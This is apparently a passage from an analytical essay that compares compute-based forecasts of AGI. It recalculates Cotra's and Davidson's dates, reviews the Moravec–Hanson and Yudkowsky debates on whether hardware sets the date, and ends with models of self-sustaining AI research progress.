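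A forecaster can still reasonably use the multiplied rate for years in which hardware grows as it did before, because the measured software gain of 3 times a year already includes whatever larger training runs contributed. The forecast becomes unreliable if it assumes slower hardware growth but keeps software improving at its old rate.

Suppose the requirement is 2 × 10^32 FLOP with mid-2025 software, and all software gains depend on scale. Each order of magnitude of hardware then brings the same gain in efficiency, so software improves threefold in a year when supply quadruples, but only by a factor of about 1.4 in a year when supply grows 1.5 times.

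| Software | Supply grows 4 times a year throughout | Supply grows 4 times a year until mid-2028, then 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2025 level | Late 2034 | Start of 2050 |
| Improves 3 times a year regardless | Autumn 2030 | Early 2032 |
| Improves only as hardware grows | Autumn 2030 | Start of 2036 |

The two assumptions about improving software give the same date if hardware grows steadily, but differ by almost four years if growth slows. The truth is probably between them, since transformers were already more efficient than LSTMs in small experiments and some other improvements worked equally well at every size tested. But new ideas also depend on hardware in another way, because researchers need computation to test them.

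Gains that depend on scale go mainly to the developers with the largest training runs. Someone who expects AI in the year when a $1,000 computer becomes fast enough can't assume that software on that computer will improve at the rate measured for the largest models.

### Why Cotra's date was too late

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2052 for transformative AI. Epoch AI describes her approach as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Her anchors estimated how much computation would be required, and her forecast had cheaper computation, higher spending and better software moving supply towards that amount.

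*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mainly blames Cotra's estimate of the software trend. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress towards transformative AI. According to Alexander, she and Davidson both expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, compared with 200% in Epoch AI's data.

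Cotra chose a slower rate than that of image recognition for two reasons. Image recognition has a simple measure of success that many researchers try to improve directly, whereas nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that didn't exist. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computation needed to train it fell by half.

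Cotra's adjustment to the image-recognition figure accounts for less than a third of her error. Her rate of 30% a year adds 0.11 orders of magnitude annually, Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted image-recognition rate adds 0.23, and threefold improvement adds 0.48. The rest of the error comes from using image recognition at a 2012 standard to predict the progress of language models.

In 2020, Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's, which mostly covered fields outside machine learning. A colleague familiar with it told her that its results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even the shortest of these is longer than the eight months later measured for language models.

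Her reasons for caution still apply to the newer figure. Predicting text is also a well-defined task on which researchers can improve performance directly, and a method that halves the compute needed to predict text may not halve the compute needed to train a model to run a research project. Alexander, by contrast, thinks a measurement on any fixed, easier task will be too low, because progress is fastest at the frontier, where researchers have the most left to improve. Measurements on long, difficult tasks would help settle this, but they require several generations of models that can do such tasks.

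The blogger Nostalgebraist argued early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs and that she had put her effort into the others. He mainly criticized her assumption that Moore's law would continue, which Alexander thinks has mattered little so far. But he also pointed out a weakness in her forecast for algorithmic progress, which came from one paper on image recognition.

### Recalculating Davidson's date

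Davidson kept the comparison between a training requirement and a growing supply, and added feedback. In his model, AI that can do some of the work attracts more investment and helps with research, so effective compute grows faster as AI improves. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his summary of the model, gives much the same definition of AGI as above: AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks. "Readily" allows organisations up to a year to adapt their work to the AI, so AGI can exist before it replaces any workers.

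Alexander gives 2043 as the model's median. Crox gives about 2040 for its original prediction of full economic automation. Crox's recalculation changed two inputs:

- Effective compute would grow about 12 times a year instead of 2.5. Epoch AI's data showed physical computation growing 4 to 5 times a year and software efficiency about 3 times.
- The requirement would be 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36, both measured with 2022 software.

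He ran the model with each change alone and with both together.

| Growth in effective compute | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5 times a year | About 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12 times a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

With the new growth rates alone, Crox's recalculation gives late 2034. It reaches 2030 only if the requirement is also 5,000 times smaller than Davidson thought. The growth rates come from measurements of training runs and software, but the smaller requirement comes from Crox's judgement of how useful AI was in 2024. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers and leaves out the smaller requirement.

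Crox estimated that the best AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If each doubling of the share of tasks between 1% and 20% takes the same increase, a system at 2.5% needs another 5.4 orders of magnitude to reach 100%. Crox put the best systems of 2024 at 10^27 FLOP with 2022 software, and multiplying by 10^5.4 gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

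Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. One piece of evidence came from METR's tests of research engineering, in which two leading models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers who had four hours. Such tests leave out much of a researcher's job, such as choosing what to work on. But the date is not very sensitive to the percentage. Raising it from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which at twelvefold growth brings the date forward by about seventeen months.

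The assumed gap in computation between partial and full automation is less certain and can matter more. Nobody has observed how much more computation a system needs to do all of the work rather than 20% of it. Each additional factor of ten in that gap delays full automation by about eleven months at twelvefold annual growth, and by two and a half years at annual growth of 2.5 times.

The simpler date formula gives a rough check on Crox's result. Going from 10^27 FLOP in late 2024 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP takes 4.9 years at 12-fold growth per year, which gives late 2029. The full model gives late 2028 because AI helps with research before it can do all the research itself. So most of the change from 2040 comes from the new inputs, and only about a year comes from AI speeding up its own development.

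The 2030 date itself is an average. Crox thought that growth at the current pace would become too expensive to sustain, so he left the model's own simulation and worked out three scenarios by hand:

| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks in 2024 | Distance from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders of magnitude | Modest slowdown | 2027 or 2028 |
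| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders of magnitude | Severe slowdown | 2035 |

The three scenarios average to about 2030, although none of them gives that year. The aggressive scenario is almost ruled out, with less than three months of 2026 left. The other two average to about 2031, but that average is little evidence of which is more likely. Crox also expected the data centres for the leading models of 2027 to cost about $10 billion, and later agreed that they would cost more.

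Alexander's figure for the older models also needs correcting. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model. Davidson's original settings support Crox's figure. In them, the share of world output spent on computing grows 19% a year, the share of that computing used for training grows 55%, and world output grows 3%. Multiplied together, these make physical computation grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, and software improvement of 30% raises that to 2.5.

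If software improves at the same rate, physical computation would have to grow 2.8 times a year for effective compute to grow 3.6 times. Cotra's model may assume this, or Alexander may have repeated the 3.6 that he gives elsewhere for Epoch AI's measured growth in physical computation.

The correction changes the explanation of why the forecasts were late. Measured in orders of magnitude, software accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between growth of 3.6 and 10.7 times a year, but only about half of the difference between 2.5 and 12. Davidson therefore underestimated the growth of training hardware almost as much as that of software.

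### Using a range for the software rate

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise criticised Cotra's report for using fixed growth rates instead of distributions that change over time. He had two more years of data than Cotra and expected software to improve faster than she did. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified software as a crucial input. Her published version gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

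The running example shows how much of the range a single value can hide. With supply quadrupling every year and a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, the software rates discussed here give these dates:

| Yearly improvement in software | Date |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2034 |
| 1.3 times, Alexander's figure for Cotra | Spring 2033 |
| 1.7 times, the rate for image recognition | Spring 2032 |
| 3 times, the rate for language models | Autumn 2030 |
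| 6 times, twice the rate for language models | Summer 2029 |

The dates for software that improves 1.3 to 6 times a year span almost four years. Slower hardware growth would widen that span, because software would then contribute more of the total. If hardware supply grew only 1.5 times a year, hardware and software together would meet the requirement in late 2044 if software improved 1.3 times a year, and in early 2034 if it improved 3 times a year.

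Hobbhahn's point that the distributions should change over time matters most when hardware growth slows. A simulation that draws the software rate separately from hardware growth will include many cases in which hardware stalls but software keeps improving at full speed. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, those cases are unrealistic, and the dates they produce make the forecast too early. One remedy is to draw the path of hardware first, then a software rate that depends on it.

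In Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), the rate of software progress depends on investment instead of being fixed. Spending on research and development makes AI more efficient, AI takes over more work, and the resulting economic output pays for further growth. Expanding computing capacity quickly costs extra in the model, to reflect the difficulty of scaling up production. Users can change the returns to research, the limits on hardware efficiency and the requirement for full automation. Lowering the returns to research therefore slows both software progress and the economic growth that pays for new hardware.

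## Testing whether hardware alone sets the date

Better software reduces the computing power a human-level system needs, and better hardware increases the amount available, but neither trend shows that anyone will build the system once there is enough. For that step, Shulman and Sandberg use the premise that researchers would probably develop software with broadly human-level abilities within two decades if processing power equal to the human brain's were inexpensive.

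Moravec's requirement of 10^14 instructions per second cost about $3,000 in AI chips in 2024, so the premise's two-decade lag would end in 2044. A larger budget gives an earlier date. Virginia Tech paid about $6 million for 10^13 operations per second in 2004. If price-performance improved by a factor of 1.5 a year after that, $10 million would have bought 10^14 by about 2008, and the lag would end in 2028. To get 2030 from the premise, a forecaster must either count a $10 million supercomputer as inexpensive or expect researchers to need far less than two decades.

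If the count starts in 2024, the premise also can't be shown false before 2044. For now, the evidence has to come from how past hardware improvements affected AI and how similar forecasts turned out.

### Evidence that hardware sets the pace

In 1998 Moravec claimed that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. As his main evidence, he recalled that these computers stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, although the price of one fell from a million dollars to tens of thousands. Speeds then rose to 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s, and robots began to do things that had seemed impossible, such as driving long distances fast.

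Robots improved just as their computers did, which would be a coincidence if the field had lacked only theory. But researchers had also gained decades of experience by then, and we can't separate the effect of better computers from that of experience using one change of pace in one field.

The AI researcher Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion, which he called the Bitter Lesson, from the later history of the field. He argued that general methods that can use more computation end up beating programs built from people's own ideas about how to solve a problem. Forecasters can use this to predict which kinds of methods will succeed, but not when, because somebody has to invent a general method before more computation can improve its results.

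In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) gives an example of researchers who had no such method. In 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Training one larger network, as a programmer today would suggest, was not a good option because wider networks helped little at the time and deeper ones did not work. Nobody therefore had a standard way to use much more computation to get better results.

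### Evidence that something else was missing

McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. AI researchers had such slow machines mainly because they lacked money, but Moravec thought McCarthy's view was another reason, since generations of students learned from him and others that they didn't need faster ones.

Nobody has shown that McCarthy was wrong about what is possible. Yudkowsky holds a similar view and imagines a textbook from the future that would explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. But McCarthy's view has been a poor guide to what would happen, because the AI systems that came closest to human abilities needed far more computation than any computer he had in the 1970s could provide.

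*Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's summary of his 2010 talk with Shulman, found a fairly weak link between hardware and AI performance in many fields. Faster machines had greatly improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, but Sandberg thought software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence.

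He suspected a bottleneck that neither money nor speed would remove. New algorithms are rare, and a researcher often has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten. If he is right, the lag depends mostly on how many years researchers have worked on the problem.

Sandberg wrote this in 2010, shortly before neural networks began to make good use of large amounts of computation. The progress since then weakens his evidence about hardware, though that progress also depended on new algorithms.

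### Whose computer matters?

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one anyone in the field can use. If it depends on the median computer, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had used anything much faster than 1 MIPS before 1990.

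Moravec replied that AI research had never had enough money for a supercomputer, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20. Chess was one of the few exceptions, because its programmers could use supercomputers that manufacturers were testing before shipping them to weapons laboratories.

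Moravec accepted that pooling equipment would help in principle. Giving all of the field's computers to 1% of its laboratories would make those laboratories a hundred times better equipped, which he estimated was worth about seven years of progress. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic this would still be a good trade, because 1% of the researchers would share 10% of the money.

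Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody handed a few researchers an enormous computer overnight. Under the conditions of the time, he still thought computer power set the pace. To show what he meant, he described a field with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the price of computation halves every year. With the same hardware budget divided among fewer people, each person's computer becomes fast enough sooner:

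| Researchers | Computing power each, compared with the start | Year in which it is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 times | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

The last row gives the earliest date for hardware, but Moravec did not believe ten people could produce AI by year 14. He thought discoveries depend partly on luck, and that so few people could not try enough ideas in that time. His forecast therefore depended on the number of researchers as well as on hardware.

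It also relied on a comparison with evolution. He thought information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times as fast. At that speed, 400 million years of vertebrate evolution would take 40 years, the time he allowed for robots to go from simple animal minds to human ones. He thought people could do this partly because evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, and engineers had already repeated much of that progress.

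Hanson replied that a complete model would need to state how many trials are necessary and how the rate of successful trials depends on both computers and researchers. Whether hardware sets the date depends on the answer. Suppose the number of useful trials each year is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the speed of their computers, and that this speed doubles every year. Hardware then sets the date almost by itself, because about half of all the trials ever made take place in the latest year. Doubling the number of researchers brings AI forward by only one year, and a field that needs a thousand times as many trials as expected finishes only ten years late.

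If each trial instead takes the same time on fast and slow computers, because people spend that time thinking, faster hardware makes no difference. Sandberg's bottleneck is close to this case. Nobody in the 1998 exchange had measurements to show which case was closer to the truth.

Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved in step with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected computer speed to be the limit. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the program's knowledge was the limit, and Moravec had not shown that progress on those problems followed hardware. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second. His answer left open how quickly anybody could collect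 that knowledge.

Another commentator, the physicist and AI researcher Włodzisław Duch, recalled that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would make but had achieved little. He thought AI needed both speed and the right structure.

Companies have since settled part of Hanson's question by spending more. In 1998 David Villa, who also commented on the paper, asked why nobody would spend $20 million or more on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec thought the project would cost hundreds of millions and that nobody with the money expected it to pay off. By 2020 that had changed. Training GPT-3 within a month takes a computer about a thousand times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, and few researchers could have afforded one. The fastest machines have mattered more than the median researcher's, so $1,000 computers are the wrong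 basis for a forecast.

### Did Moravec forecast AI for 2010?

Writers who judge these forecasts disagree about what Moravec predicted in *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue with invented versions of several forecasters, and its Moravec expects strong AI in about 2010. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also gives 2010.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the book's sentence about 2010 only gives the date when a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough. The section that makes the forecast is titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, counting from 1988.

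Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures model, looked through the book and took the forty years to mean the time until a personal computer has humanlike processing power. He also found a passage where Moravec expected the robots working alongside people in half a century to reason far better than humans, and to see and move about as well as humans do. That puts fully humanlike machines no later than about 2038.

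Moravec's forecast is better read as about 2028, because his later summary of the book, humanlike performance on $10,000 personal computers in forty years, agrees with the heading. None of these passages is a forecast of AI for 2010. To get that date, a reader has to make two assumptions that Moravec didn't make: that somebody would use the first sufficient supercomputer for AI, and that the software would work at once.

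His other writing from the period also fits the later date. In *The Universal Robot*, from 1991, he hoped that another decade of faster computers would produce robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. Reaching human-level AI by 2010 would then have required going from those robots to human intelligence in nine years.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the dates predicted by two more forecasters who reasoned from the brain's computing power, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ray Kurzweil. I. J. Good's forecast is the oldest of the group.

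| Forecaster | Made | Hardware predicted | AI predicted | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | Components keep shrinking until machines can match the brain | 1993, give or take ten years | AI date missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $10 million before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | About 2028 | Both hardware forecasts met early; AI date still ahead |
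| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second in cheap machines in the 2020s | About 2038 | Hardware forecast about right; AI date still ahead |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 (figure from 2001) | 2029 | Hardware missed by a factor of about 600; AI date still ahead |
| Legg | 2001 | Enough to match the brain's operations per second | 50% chance by 2028 | AI date still ahead |

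The only AI date in the table that has passed is Good's, and it was wrong. The others have not arrived yet, so the table can't yet be used to show that the method works. Moravec was also less consistent than his row suggests. In the 1998 exchange he told Villa that he was working patiently "towards AI around 2020", which is about eighteen years earlier than the date in his book and, if read literally, was also wrong.

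The hardware forecasts have a better record, though Kurzweil's is an exception. If computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5 a year from 2024 H100 prices, $1,000 will not buy his 2 × 10^16 calculations per second until about 2040, seventeen years after the date he gave. If AI arrives in 2029, he will have named the right year even though the computer he based it on will not yet be available for $1,000. A defender could reply that he only got the budget wrong, since about $600,000 of H100s reached that speed in 2024. The date would then depend more on spending than on the price trend he relied on.

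Moravec's 1988 forecast raises the opposite problem. A supercomputer reached his requirement of 10^13 operations per second by 2004, or by 2008 according to Yudkowsky. Cheap machines also reached it early, since that much speed cost about $300 in H100s in 2024. If the requirement was right, builders with supercomputers have had enough hardware for at least eighteen years, which is already a longer lag than a 2030 forecast usually allows.

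The usual reply is that 10^13 was too low because it leaves out the computation for training. That may be correct, but it shows why the hardware argument is hard to test. When AI fails to appear on time, a forecaster can conclude either that researchers are slow to write the software or that the requirement was higher than anyone thought. A forecaster can make the lag look short after every failure by raising the requirement, so a fair test needs a requirement fixed in advance.

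Moravec's animal comparisons offer an earlier but imperfect check on the lag. In 1991 he expected reptile-like robots in about ten years. In 1998 he said robots had not reached the level of a lizard and expected them to by 2010, so in seven years his predicted date had slipped by about nine. In 2004 he compared the computers in the latest self-navigating vehicles to the brain of a guppy. Some of the delay may come from software, but Moravec had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold in the meantime.

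The method's record also depends on which forecasters are counted. In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI that improves itself beyond human ability. He counts that forecast as another failure of reasoning from biology. People who discuss the method's record tend to mention Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates are still ahead, and leave out Good and the young Yudkowsky, whose dates have passed.

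Yudkowsky explains the dates by what he calls Platt's law, after Charles Platt's remark to Vinge. Under this law, forecasters put AI about thirty years away whenever they make the forecast, because thirty years sounds reasonable. The dates in the table were 23 to 40 years away when forecasters chose them, and Cotra's median was about 32. Platt's law may explain how Kurzweil and Legg chose their dates, but they have kept those dates for around 25 years rather than postponing them.

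### What AI could do when hardware passed 10^14

Judging by H100 prices, a machine costing a few thousand dollars could perform Moravec's 10^14 operations per second by 2024. Gaming graphics cards usually cost less for the same speed, so some home computers probably reached it earlier. If speed per dollar improves by 30% to 50% a year, H100-type chips with that speed will cost $1,000 between early 2027 and late 2028.

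Reaching this threshold did not produce a humanlike machine. By late 2024, leading AI models wrote fluent text and working programs and did well on METR's tests of research engineering. But companies had trained these models on thousands of chips, and a computer performing 10^14 operations per second could have run only a small model at a useful speed.

AI has improved a great deal since then. METR estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least sixteen hours. In September 2026 OpenAI said its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still directed the work and set priorities. Neither claim amounts to AGI or concerns the robots Moravec had in mind.

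This timing fits Moravec's forecast. He expected cheap hardware in the 2020s and humanlike machines later, and AI has come much closer to people in the decade when the hardware became cheap. The timing supports his explanation less well, because the models behind this progress needed training runs he left out of the requirement and budgets he thought nobody would provide.

### Yudkowsky's objection

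Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Available hardware is rising, and the amount needed falls as knowledge grows, so AI becomes possible when the two meet. Forecasters have a good graph of available hardware but no graph of the other two factors, so they can't tell when that will happen.

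He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is the wrong guide to how much computation AGI will need. It shows how much evolution needed for a design built from slow and noisy parts, and human programmers will use a different design. He compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

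The comparison with power is too strong in one respect. Computation, unlike power, has a regular connection with ability, since researchers have measured how language models of a given type improve with more training computation. A more efficient chip can run the same model on fewer watts. But those measurements only compare language models with each other, so they don't show how much training a model would need to equal a person, or whether a figure taken from the brain is anywhere near that amount.

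Cotra's model allowed for software progress by assuming that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculated that, at this rate, researchers using only 2017 methods could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. Researchers using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, with eight to sixteen times the computation. He found both implausible, noting that in 2006 nobody knew how to train networks with many layers.

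Later work supports him on language models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by much more than a factor of two. A single falling curve for the compute requirement can hide such changes of method.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the architecture Cotra assumed would work at all. He suspected that if somebody enlarged GPT-3 to the size she calculated for a brain, it would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, roughly where he expected GPT-4 to be. AI models have since gone well past GPT-4. This counts against his guess but doesn't disprove it, because developers also changed how they train the models and now let them reason at length before answering.

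Yudkowsky claims both that the brain estimate is almost useless for forecasting the date and that Cotra's date was too late. In his dialogue, a character speaking for Open Philanthropy objects that an estimate can't be both uninformative and predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that this objection has some merit. He keeps the first claim as his criticism of the method and bases the second on his own view of how AI will develop.

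He was reluctant to give a date of his own, but *Biological Anchors*, an overview of the dispute, reports that he made a not entirely serious bet on 2030, at even odds, with the economist Bryan Caplan. Cotra's forecast turned out to be too late, mainly because she underestimated software. That supports his second claim and fits his warning about unmeasured knowledge, but it doesn't show that a compute-based model with better inputs would fail.

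### Replies to Yudkowsky

Carl Shulman, who had presented the 2010 premise with Sandberg, replied that a good model should include computation, labour and time, but that forecasters should concentrate on computation because it has changed most. The computation used for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. He thinks hardware accounts for more of past progress than human labour does, partly because faster machines make new algorithms worth using and let researchers run more experiments.

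This emphasis differs from that of the 2010 talk, which found that software often brought bigger jumps. Shulman cited newer evidence, including experiments that combined old and new chess programs with old and new hardware. Christiano described the results of one. The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A team could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation by using a modern program, or while spending well over 1,000 times less on computation by using modern hardware. By this measure, hardware had contributed several times as much as software.

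Christiano then asked what it would take to reach the 2015 standard instead. Software now looked far more important, because the old programs could hardly reach that standard however fast the computer was. Both results come from the same programs, so a claim that hardware or software explains most of the progress is incomplete unless it specifies the level of performance.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Shulman that a constant number of researchers can still produce a growing stock of algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean that algorithms stay the same. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computation would let a 1960s chatbot such as Eliza compete with GPT-3. Shulman replied that the new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software research consists of adapting to faster machines.

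Another commenter, Mark Xu, offered a model that fits both observations. Each algorithm improves with more computation up to a certain range, beyond which the gains shrink quickly. A new algorithm may be only a little better at small scale, but it keeps improving after the old one has stopped. In this model, researchers find new algorithms soon after hardware makes them useful, so progress appears to follow hardware.

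Xu's model is the best defence of a short lag, but it depends heavily on what "soon" means. Kosoy doubted that performance would follow one smooth curve while researchers moved between very different algorithms. In the Netflix Prize example, researchers had more computation than their methods could use, so hardware was ahead of software, at least for a time. A test would compare the year each major algorithm first became affordable to run at a useful size with the year it was invented. Consistently short gaps would support Moravec and Shulman, and long or irregular ones would support Yudkowsky.

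Jacob Cannell, who forecasts AI from comparisons with the brain, disputed the claim that biology is a poor guide for such forecasts. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and took this as one sign that its software is also inefficient. Cannell thinks the energy figure is almost certainly wrong. He also argues that AI researchers partly copy the brain, so their designs may end up needing similar amounts of computation even though they didn't evolve.

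Others replied to Cannell that a brain can use energy well and still need many more operations than a good computer program would. Cannell himself agreed that Cotra gave too much weight to enlarging the networks of her day. His own model assumes that the ability of a brain or a network is roughly proportional to its total training computation:

P = C × T

C is the computation in each cycle and T is the number of training cycles. From this he estimates about a 75% chance that AGI will exist by 2032. Someone can therefore accept the comparison with biology and still reject Cotra's date.

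Holden Karnofsky's defence relies less on comparisons with the brain. He accepts that evolution and human research are very different, but doesn't think this rules out the guess that people will need no more computation than evolution did. Yudkowsky's own argument that engineers can be more efficient than biology seems to support that upper limit. On Cotra's figures, even the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

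An upper limit on the computation needed isn't enough to establish the date. Researchers could have 10^41 FLOP and still lack the program if they don't know how to reproduce what evolution did. The AI researcher Adam Shimi similarly objected that people and evolution search for intelligence so differently that anyone using one to predict the other must first show a connection. He also thought a full simulation of evolution would give a valid upper bound, but one too large to be of much use in predicting the date.

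### What each side counts as success

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the method's record surprisingly good compared with what other people at the time would probably have said. The forecasters say this even though they believe Moravec predicted AGI for 2010. They don't cite a survey from 1988 or 2000, so their claim about what other people would have said is quite uncertain.

They do cite a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Suppose that academics around 2000 would also have answered 2047. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 would then be closer if AGI arrives before 2038, and the academics' would be closer if it arrives later. The method looks good today largely because many forecasters now also expect AGI around 2030.

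In most of the forecasters' own simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. They praise using computation as a guide to dates, which is a weaker claim than saying that sufficient hardware sets the date.

Shulman and Christiano likewise judge the method by comparing it with the alternatives. Shulman thinks forecasts from inputs such as computation and labour do fairly well by the standards of technology forecasting, which are low. Christiano thinks that predictions for the 2020s and 2030s compare well with those from every other method. By this standard, a forecast that is off by ten years can still count as a success if the alternatives are off by thirty.

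Yudkowsky requires a forecast to get the causes of AI right as well as the date. He also thinks a model good enough to time AI decades ahead should make bold, correct predictions about the next few years. If AI arrives in 2029 by a route Kurzweil did not foresee, on hardware he did not describe, Yudkowsky could call the date's accuracy a coincidence while the AI Futures forecasters count it as a success.

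Both sides could track progress against Cotra's anchors as a test, because she fixed the requirements in 2020. If software has improved threefold a year since then, the earlier example of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in mid-2025 was worth about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 software. Effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would then have passed the adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP in about mid-2024. If it keeps growing twelvefold a year, it will pass the short-horizon figure of 10^31 in early 2027 and the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 in mid-2030.

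Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to design a suitable model. If transformative AI has not appeared by mid-2029, either the lifetime anchor was too low or designing the model takes longer than she assumed. If it appears within a few years of one of these dates, the hardware argument will have passed a test that its defenders did not adjust afterwards, though Yudkowsky could still question whether the successful system resembled the one she described.

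## From sufficient hardware to a singularity

A company that has enough hardware in 2029 and trains a system with human abilities in 2030 has not yet produced a singularity. It has a system that can do a person's intellectual work, while technology still advances at a speed people can follow. Between sufficient hardware and a singularity, four things have to happen:

1. A training run has to produce the system.
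2. The owner has to be able to afford enough copies to matter.
3. Those copies have to speed up AI research.
4. The faster research has to keep producing AI that speeds it up further.

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI more capable than large organisations of people. They see four routes to it from AGI: more computation, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves itself. Self-improvement is the one they think could make progress faster than exponential.

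Running enough copies may be easy. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the computers used to train a leading model could later run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work might need to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

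### When improvement sustains itself

Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI can do all AI research, assuming nobody adds hardware. Better software lets the same computers do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

In their simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and just over one month, and progress speeds up. If each doubling kept taking three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

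Without new hardware, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1, where r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a first doubling that takes one month. If r stays constant, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take very different times:

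| r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice the last | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 4.5 years |
| 1 | Same as the last | 10 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter than the last | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter than the last | 2.7 months |

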